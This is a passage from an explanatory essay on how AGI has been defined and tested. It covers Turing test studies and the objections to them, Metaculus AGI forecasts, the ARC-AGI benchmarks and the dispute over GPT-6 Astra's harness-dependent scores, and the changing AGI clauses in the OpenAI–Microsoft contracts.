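The Finnish result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers counted a pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, a standard that is easier to meet with fewer judges. With 36 verdicts, a significance test would usually fail to distinguish judges who were right 60% of the time from judges who were guessing. The study also did not include a weak program like ELIZA to check whether these judges could identify any machine. It does show that longer conversations in a less common language did not expose the model in the obvious way the researchers had predicted.

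### Objections from before and after the pass

Jones and Bergen mention a count of more than 800 claims and counterarguments about the Turing test. Many of the objections to their result predate it, so critics who repeat them now have not moved the goalposts.

The complaint that the conversations are too short is at least as old as the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, which called for two-hour interviews. The complaint about untrained judges is arguably as old, because two hours with a suspicious questioner differs greatly from a chat between strangers. Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast events, opened *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), whose title lists the features that Jones and Bergen's first studies lacked. Their 15-minute games partly answer the complaint about length, but nobody has yet answered the one about expertise. Participants who knew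 more about language models were no better at identifying the person, but that knowledge is different from practice at detecting chatbots.

People can easily overrate their own skill at spotting a program. The LessWrong post reports that even an unpractised judge could typically do so within two minutes in an online guessing game. *Who are you?* describes a game of this kind played by more than 1.5 million people, who recognised a program only 60% of the time when they were paired with one.

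A deeper objection is that a machine could imitate thought without thinking. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a person who knows no Chinese could follow a rulebook to write sensible Chinese replies without understanding them. A year later Ned Block described a machine that looks up a stored reply for every possible conversation. It would pass the test but, Block thought, have the intelligence of a toaster. If Searle and Block are right, no transcript can prove that a machine thinks. But if a program without thought is as likely to pass as one with it, the decades in which every program failed were also no evidence against machine thought.

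Steve Worswick, who wrote Mitsuku, made a more practical version of this point after his win in 2018. He said that a program that can give the exact population of Norway seems less human than one that can't, although it is more useful. Jones and Bergen now draw a similar conclusion, that the test measures how human a program seems rather than how intelligent it is. They reached it after a program had passed the test, but Worswick's remark shows that the reason for it was already available in 2018.

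Other objections followed the result. One is that the models needed a persona written by the researchers. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a model with none would identify itself as an AI. They concede that the models' failure without the persona is significant, because it suggests that the models could not work out on their own what would seem human. In the Finnish study, however, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT and had it write its own instructions, and it passed with those.

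Another new objection is that GPT-4.5 did too well. If interrogators pick the machine as the human 73% of the time, they can tell the two apart and are only attaching the wrong label. This is logically correct, but by the same standard an unusually charming person would fail the test, since some people would win more than half of their games against other people. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done better if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

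Sometimes a written criterion settles a dispute quickly. In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader argued that nobody should say AI had passed until it did so under stricter conditions. The reader conceded after being shown the terms Turing had set. The stricter test is different from Turing's, though it might still be more informative.

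### Andrew Ng's replacement

In January 2026 the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test. The candidate, a program or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software. A judge designs several days of work, which the candidate does not know about in advance. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) gives the example of a call-centre operator who goes through training, takes calls and receives feedback along the way. The program passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

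Ng argues that the original test rewards the wrong things, and cites the Loebner contest, where programs needed to imitate typing errors to fool judges. He also thinks companies abuse the term AGI by setting very low standards for it and claiming to be close. His test keeps the best feature of Turing's, a judge who can probe wherever the machine seems weak, but doesn't require the machine to deceive anyone.

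Ng's test is unfinished as an indicator. He does not say how many judges a program must face, how close to the professional it has to come, or who will pay for days of skilled labour on both sides. He also does not say how many kinds of work it must do, so if a program succeeded at call-centre work, a critic could still ask for accountancy. Ng did say beforehand what he would conclude from either result, which many people who propose tests never do. If every system failed, he would take it as a useful correction to hype, and if one passed, he would accept that its makers had built something extremely valuable.

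### What Metaculus requires

Forecasters who want to predict AGI need a definition they can check, and Metaculus wrote two. An early version of its easier question was Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The site later replaced "Artificial General Intelligence" in the title with "weakly general AI" and kept most of the criteria. A single system has to meet all four:

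- **A Turing test.** It must reliably pass one "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
- **Winograd schemas.** It must score at least 90% on a robust set of the pronoun puzzles.
- **School mathematics.** From images of the pages, it must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American university entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020.
- **A video game.** It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

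Anyone can still run three of these tests, because the puzzles, the old exam papers and the game all exist. The fourth, the Loebner Prize, had already ended when the question opened in January 2020, so forecasters have to imagine how a system would have done in it. The early version of the question also required that the system had seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which no outsider could have verified, and Metaculus later dropped that condition.

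Metaculus has had trouble resolving Turing test questions before. In September 2021 it opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031, and about a month later the site resolved the question as ambiguous. On another question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters gave a 60% chance. By December 2024 that question had closed and was awaiting resolution.

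The phrase "of the type" keeps the main question from ending the same way, but it leaves room for argument about which tests count. Metaculus administrators have said they read it as an adversarial test by reasonably well-informed judges. On that reading, neither Jones and Bergen's volunteers nor the Finnish ones would qualify as judges. Others read it more loosely. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), in February 2026 the management professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria as met, with only the Atari game left. His three included the Turing test, which the LessWrong post had called the hardest of the four.

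The evidence he cited does not support his count. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, but its conversations lasted five minutes rather than the prize's 25. He credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schema test, but it scored 88.3% on the original set, just below the required score. For the exam he cited a third model, GPT-4, but the rules require a single system that can do all the tasks and can also, for example, explain its exam answers. A current model might well meet all three conditions, but nobody has shown that one does.

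Under the rules, if people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The question can also resolve without a public demonstration if a developer makes a confident and credible statement that its system meets the criteria.

The site's harder question concerns the "first general AI system". *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the play-money betting site Manifold, copies its criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that allows images and audio as well as text. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. The exam and programming sets are public, but the long Turing test, like the Loebner final, takes place only if somebody organises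 it.

### Why the date moved later

AI systems improved a great deal between the summers of 2025 and 2026, yet the forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved further off. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. It was October 2027 two months later and June 2028 in June 2026.

| Date of forecast | Median for "weakly general AI" | Time still to wait |
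|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |

Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* recorded an even earlier median, 18 October 2025. The median for the harder question moved much less in 2026. It was September 2032 in March (according to Longterm Wiki), November 2032 in June (on Metaculus), and October 2032 in late July.

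A possible explanation is that the easier question partly measures whether anyone will bother to run the tests. Since October 2025, its median has stayed about two years away. This would happen if forecasters saw a constant chance of about 3% a month of some event, such as a laboratory deciding to stage a Loebner-style contest. If they were waiting only for better models, and the models kept improving as expected, the wait should have shortened.

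The dates alone cannot establish this, because any forecast of when something will happen tends to move later while it does not happen. In August 2025 forecasters put a 25% chance on resolution by 9 January 2026 and 50% by 19 April 2027. By late July 2026, the dates to which they had assigned roughly a third of their probability had passed without resolution. A forecaster who removes that third, rescales the rest to 100% and learns nothing else gets a new median between autumn 2028 and mid-2029, depending on how she spreads the probability between the published dates. The actual median was August 2028. The passing of time is therefore enough to explain the delay, even if no forecaster became more pessimistic about AI.

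Still, a year of progress did strikingly little to pull the date forward. Forecasters apparently did not think the abilities that had improved were the ones still missing. The remaining obstacle might be finding someone willing to run the tests, but it might also be Montezuma's Revenge, a game that few companies now have a reason to teach their models. One Manifold trader bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the game and the requirement for a single unified system. Another, in a Manifold market that requires a long Turing test, said the outcome depended on someone taking the trouble to build the test and on a company letting its model pose as a human.

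Two forecasts from October 2025 offer a rough check on this explanation. On Barnett's (2020) question about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Metaculus users gave an AI an 85% chance of passing before 2030. The median forecast for the long, informed, adversarial test was May 2029, which implies only a little over a 50% chance by the same deadline. Both tests are long and demanding, but the bet has a committee to organise one, so its higher forecast fits the explanation. However, the gap may have little to do with the committee, because the questions differ in their rules and drew different forecasters, and traders in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil only a 60% chance in July 2025.

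Some evidence also counts against the explanation. Jones and Bergen ran nearly 400 games of 15 minutes, and two researchers in Finland ran longer ones with four gift cards as prizes. A university could hold 25-minute rounds with expert judges, and a developer could resolve the question just by making a credible claim. The obstacle is a lack of interest, which could change in a week.

A single median forecast doesn't show whether forecasters doubt that AI can pass the tests or that anyone will run them. A 50% chance of resolution by August 2028 could reflect a 90% chance that someone runs all the tests by then and a 56% chance that a system passes if they do, or a 56% chance that the tests are run and a 90% chance of a pass. Forecasters with the first set of beliefs think AI still has some way to go, while those with the second think it is nearly there. Metaculus could distinguish between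 these views by asking separately whether anyone will run the tests and, if they do, whether a system will pass.

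## ARC-AGI, a benchmark replaced twice by its authors

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought the Turing test had misled his field because it leaves the meaning of intelligence to judges who have no clear definition of it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) offered a definition and a set of puzzles based on it. The puzzles grew into a series of tests named ARC-AGI. AI systems now score above 90% on the first two versions, and the best result on the third is 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on which software runs the model.

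### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is a poor measure because developers can raise it as much as they like by giving a system more built-in knowledge or more practice. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a card game, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

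This gave Chollet an answer to people who complain of the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with the general ability she uses to learn other things. A chess program's skill, however, may come from its programmers' intelligence. Chollet concluded that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task is to learn new skills across a broad range. He also claimed that his puzzles could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", so he could not fairly dismiss a good score on them without some reason to think that it came from knowledge or training data supplied by developers.

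An ARC puzzle typically shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives typical rules such as completing a pattern, letting objects drop as if under gravity, or removing everything except the largest structure. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the correct output for a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers should not help. The rules require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry.

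### Three versions

For years, programs did badly at puzzles that took people about 30 seconds. The winner of the first formal contest, in 2020, solved 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By early 2024 companies had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) the best scores were only about 34%. Later that year the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, held a contest in which the top score was 55.5%.

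OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, did much better. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that it scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet, who wrote the announcement, called this a genuine breakthrough. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a post on LessWrong, objected to comparing its score with those of models that had not been trained on the puzzles. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

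ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, so people needed about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reported at the March 2025 launch that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while AI reasoning systems scored in single digits. Three months earlier, Chollet had written that o3 might score under 30% on the new version. The released o3 scored no more than 3%, and the best contest entry that year scored 24%. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

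ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the goal. At launch, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) listed scores between 0.1% and 0.5% for models from four leading companies. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overtook it in September.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
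|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2019 | 24 March 2025 | 25 March 2026 |
| Human performance | About 30 seconds per puzzle | At least two people solved each puzzle | At least two of ten people finished each game |
| Best early AI score | 20% (2020 contest) | Under 10% | 0.5% |
| Latest AI score | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

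Scores on the third version depend partly on efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI took, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. A model could therefore score 62.7% overall by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on most levels and failing the rest.

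ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, though for many games six or more did. The human baseline is roughly the median among people who completed a level, so those who gave up do not affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but a typical person would clearly not score 100% under the rule that ARC Prize applies to AI.

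### Two scores on one day

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same set of private games. The main difference between the two tests was the harness, the software that runs the model and passes it each screen of the game. A language model does not remember earlier requests by itself, so the harness also controls what information it has from them.

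ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, let Astra keep only the notes it wrote in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness used memory features that OpenAI had designed for its models. These preserved Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

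OpenAI had criticised the official harness five weeks earlier. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings ensures fair comparisons. Human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, so discarding a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage to them. But if each company supplies its own memory software, a higher score may reflect the software more than the model.

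ARC Prize also had a good reason to distrust harnesses, because engineers who know the games can build their own solutions into the software. In one of the foundation's tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, which uses documented features that any developer can call, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes. Still, ARC Prize had written in April that it would use no harness for official scores, and it did not announce that it would report both results until the post that gave them.

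If two people had bet in August on whether any model would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year, they could have disagreed in September about whether the bet was already won, unless their rules named the harness. Comparisons between models should also use the same harness. Some news reports, including The Next Web's, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times as high.

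Even the standard set-up changed during the year. ARC Prize's social media thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced new instructions that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. The foundation did not retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The new instructions probably had little effect, since the thread reported a score of only 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

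### The rule for recognising AGI

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, although executives at OpenAI and Nvidia did. Chollet had written in his o3 announcement of December 2024 that AGI will be here when creating tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible".

He published this rule alongside the first score that came close to beating his test, which could look like moving the goalposts. However, he also wrote that he had already said dozens of times that year that the test could not settle whether a system was AGI. The rule also fits the way he had designed the puzzles. By 2026, ARC Prize was defining AGI as the ability to learn every skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. An AI could count as AGI under the rule but not under this definition if it managed every easy task anyone could think of, yet needed far more practice than a medical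 student to learn surgery.

If the December 2024 rule is taken literally, nobody could ever show that it had been met. A single task that is easy for people and hard for AI would prove that AGI had not arrived, but no number of failed attempts to devise one would prove that it had. Under this rule, the claim that AGI has arrived can therefore be falsified, as Popper would want, but the claim that it has not arrived cannot, because a sceptic who cannot name a task can always say that designers have not looked hard enough.

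The rule also does not specify how many people must succeed before a task counts as easy, or whether tasks that need a body, such as folding laundry, count. ARC Prize requires two out of ten people to finish a game before including it, which is a generous reading of "easy for regular humans".

The rule also doesn't specify who decides when it has been met. ARC Prize is the obvious candidate, but it would have to announce that the tasks it works to find no longer exist. Some of its funders might welcome that announcement, though. In November 2025, ARC Prize announced that five AI laboratories were sponsoring the third version of the benchmark. It also set up an independent academic panel to audit the testing process.

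ARC Prize could make the rule resolvable. For example, it could give a team of designers one year to find a task that is easy for people and hard for models. A task would count as easy if eight out of ten untrained people solve it within 20 minutes, and as hard if the best general-purpose models fail it more than half the time with their ordinary memory features switched on. If the team found no such task, an outside panel would declare the rule met. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* already has a criterion of this kind, since it offers $700,000 for a score of 100%.

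### Did the authors move the goalposts?

ARC Prize was planning each new version before a model had passed the previous one. Work on the second version began in 2022, long before o3, and work on the third had begun by December 2024, before the second was released. In March 2026 the foundation planned yearly releases up to version 5, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), which summarises an interview with ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop. In April, when the best official score on version 3 was 0.5%, the foundation was recruiting someone to lead work on version 4.

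In 2019, Chollet also gave the main reason for discounting high scores when he wrote that a system can acquire any skill with enough training data. ARC Prize now believes that training data raised scores on the first two versions, whether or not companies intended it. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, ARC Prize cites a Gemini model that used the correct number codes for ARC's colours although nobody had given it the codes. Cognizant's result also supports this view. Its tiny model, trained only on ARC data, solved about 76% of the first version's public test puzzles after roughly four hours on one chip, but only about 17% on the second version.

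The ARC Prize Foundation has also been fairly honest about its own predictions. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even when the AI finished a game. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and the foundation reported that its hypothesis had failed.

On the other hand, ARC Prize put "AGI" in the name of a test that it says cannot show AGI. In April 2025, its website displayed "AGI remains unsolved" above o3's low scores, so it was willing to draw attention to AGI when models did badly. A test can legitimately be better at ruling out AGI than at confirming it if its authors say so beforehand, as these authors did. There is also some doubt about what this test rules out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the series may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general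 intelligence.

A more serious problem is how the designers choose the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the 2025 contest, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers look for tasks that current models fail, the first scores will be low whether AGI is two years away or fifty. The 0.5% score at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 was therefore very weak evidence of how far off AGI was. The foundation calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target".

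How long each version lasts is more informative. AI took five years to reach 87.5% on the first version, at most sixteen months to pass 90% on the second, and just over five months to reach 99.9% on the third with the adapter. Part of the acceleration may come from companies paying more attention to the tests, and nobody has yet passed 90% on the third version with the Standard harness. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on people to obtain 135 for version 3. It could offer a better measure by publishing the share of candidates that people find easy and current models fail. If that share kept falling, that would suggest such tasks were running out, well before anyone could call them impossible to find.

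In late October 2026, the news site EconoTimes was still reporting the September results, and ARC Prize had scheduled its contest results for 4 December. The foundation is considering how its next tests could evaluate recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, and open-ended innovation. Most people cannot do the first and would find the second very hard. A low AI score on such a test might reveal an important limitation, but under Chollet's rule, only if ordinary people found the test easy would the score be evidence that AGI has not been reached.

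## OpenAI's definition of AGI from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI had published a definition of AGI eight years before its president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that Astra was AGI. For most of that time, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its biggest outside investor, attached legal and financial consequences to a declaration of AGI, so both companies had reason to care what the term meant and who would decide whether AGI had been achieved.

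### The Charter and the first licence

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition refers to real-world work that employers pay for, but "most" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. For example, if office work made up 40% of jobs and 55% of wages, a system that outperformed people at all office work but no manual work would be AGI by wages but not by jobs. The Charter also doesn't specify whether the system has to outperform a typical worker or the best one, or whether it counts if it costs more than the person it outperforms. It doesn't set a test or a deadline, or specify who decides whether a system qualifies.

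Alongside this definition, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This trigger specifies both a probability and a time period, which most statements about AGI do not, but OpenAI did not say who would estimate the probability or judge whether a project shared its values.

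When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. In the same announcement, Brockman described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. This differs from the Charter's definition. A system that did ordinary office work better than office workers might satisfy the Charter without reaching expert level in any science. Brockman's description might fit a system that knew medicine, law and physics as well as leading specialists but needed a person to direct every step, and so was not "highly autonomous". *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses another wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

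The differences had little practical effect in 2019, when, according to OpenAI, developers still had to do a lot of manual engineering for each task. Microsoft also was not guaranteed a right to everything short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

### Six people and $100 billion

In November 2023, VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point. Three of the six, Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever, were OpenAI executives. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought it unusual for a board to decide something so specific but saw no legal obstacle. The lawyer Suzy Fulton told VentureBeat that it might not be clear whether this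 was the right way to make the decision until the board had made it.

The board had reasons both for and against declaring AGI. A declaration would have kept Microsoft from getting OpenAI's most valuable technology. But OpenAI also needed money for computing, and Altman said that month that he hoped Microsoft would invest more. Forecasting the declaration therefore meant predicting how six people would weigh these interests, as well as what AI would be able to do.

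OpenAI and Microsoft reached a further, unpublished agreement in 2023. The news site The Information reported its contents in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a summary of the terms, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this condition was added to a definition much like the Charter's, so a system would have to both outperform people at most valuable work and be able to generate those profits.

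Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. If two companies released equally capable systems and undercut each other's prices, both might never earn $100 billion. A system that could only choose advertisements might earn that much if it did so extremely well. An accountant could check a profit already earned, but the reported condition concerned the ability to generate one, which somebody would have had to estimate.

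The condition makes more sense as protection for investors. Without it, OpenAI's board could have declared AGI and cut Microsoft off before Microsoft had made its money back. The condition required OpenAI to have technology that could pay its early investors in full before the board could declare AGI. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the condition probably ruled out a declaration for several years, however capable the models became.

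### A panel to check the declaration

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its profit-making arm. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding consent because it wanted the AGI clause removed. Fortune (2025) says Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration of AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to terms on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would have exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even if they were AGI.

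The panel was an improvement because it was independent of both companies. OpenAI had an obvious motive to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a motive to delay. Microsoft by then owned about 27% of OpenAI, so for each dollar of revenue share it lost to a declaration, it would have regained very roughly 27 cents through its shares.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies announced neither the panel's members nor its criteria. The panel could also act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to announce it, the experts would have had nothing to verify. Outsiders could therefore have learned very little from years without a verified declaration.

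The same agreement also set thresholds for computing power, which was easier to measure than AGI because engineers at both companies could count the computing a model had used without agreeing on what intelligence is. Microsoft could now pursue AGI itself, but its models would be subject to the thresholds if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared. The companies didn't publish the figures and said only that they were much larger than the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

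The heads of both companies had meanwhile dismissed the term. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said earlier that year that claiming an AGI milestone would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive at a single moment and now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. This view is reasonable, but it fits badly with a contract under which a single declaration of AGI would end several of Microsoft's rights.

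### Fixed dates instead of AGI

On 27 February 2026, in a joint statement with Microsoft about new funding and partners, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same" but did not give the definition. If it was still the one The Information had described, AGI required the ability to make about $100 billion, though nobody outside the two companies could confirm this.

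Two months later, the companies amended the agreement again. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", but the total would be capped. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, though no longer exclusively, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Verge, a technology news site, both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applies. The full contract is not public, but the phrase about technology progress is hard to read any other way.

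| Agreement | Who could declare AGI | Known criterion | Time limit | Effect of a declaration on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | None published | None published | No licence to AGI |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Reportedly, the ability to make about $100 billion for early investors | None published | No licence to AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if a panel agreed | None published | 2030 for research methods, 2032 for models and products | Loss of exclusivity, revenue share and research access |
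| April 2026 | Nobody | None | 2030 for payments, 2032 for the licence | None in the published terms |

After the change, Microsoft no longer had to fear that a declaration of AGI would stop its income, and OpenAI had a cap on what it owed and the freedom to work with Microsoft's competitors. The companies had enough money at stake to pay for the best experts and lawyers, yet they preferred calendar dates to an indicator of AGI. They may have doubted that any panel could determine whether AGI had been achieved, or they may have had commercial reasons unrelated to AGI.

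OpenAI also published new principles that April. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they give AGI less weight than the 2018 Charter did. OpenAI promises in them to be "transparent about when, how, and why" its operating principles change. Its February statement that an undisclosed definition of AGI was unchanged would not have met that standard.

### "AGI has arrived"

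Once the clause was gone, OpenAI could call a model AGI without starting a dispute with Microsoft. After OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman said "the AGI era" was beginning. He said in an interview that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

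Brockman did not use the Charter's definition, and OpenAI's published results would not have been enough to show that Astra met it. Those results included scores of 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on a test called AutomationBench. To show that Astra outperformed people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI would have needed to list the kinds of work, weight them, and compare Astra with workers in each. Brockman's words "for me personally" also made his claim an opinion rather than a company declaration. Under the terms in force from October 2025 to April 2026, that distinction could have been worth a great deal of money.

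Huang had already said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He cited the success of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. AGI could not have first arrived with Astra if it had already arrived by March. Huang might have meant different things by the word each time, but he did not say so. He said in September that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would soon come online, so he had a commercial reason to celebrate the model.

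Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus was right that Huang's post gave readers nothing to check. But a claim made without a definition can still be true under some reasonable one, so the next step is to test Astra against definitions that other people have written down.

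### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society, which has links to an academic conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The society first conceded that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The AI researcher Toby Walsh went further in Information Age, saying that the "general" in AGI probably means "there will never be a single test".

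The society had no results for Astra on the first two tests in its table, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, and relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. A system passes the Lovelace test if it can create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. Other tests on the list require a body or a long time. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and in the robot student test, a machine has to take a university degree. Supporters and critics of the claim about Astra could each choose the tests that suit them from such a list, especially when nobody has run most of them on the model.

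The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter closely resembles an older employment test, proposed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson in 2005, in which a machine must do the jobs that people do for pay. Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. With a list of jobs and an agreed standard for each, OpenAI and Microsoft could have written a figure for this fraction into a contract, although measuring it would have been slow and expensive.

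The society also warned against crediting Astra with another model's work. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem about the equations that describe moving fluids. An unreleased, more capable model produced the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. Crediting Astra with the proof would repeat Mollick's mistake of combining three models' results to meet the Metaculus criteria.

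### Two fixed yardsticks

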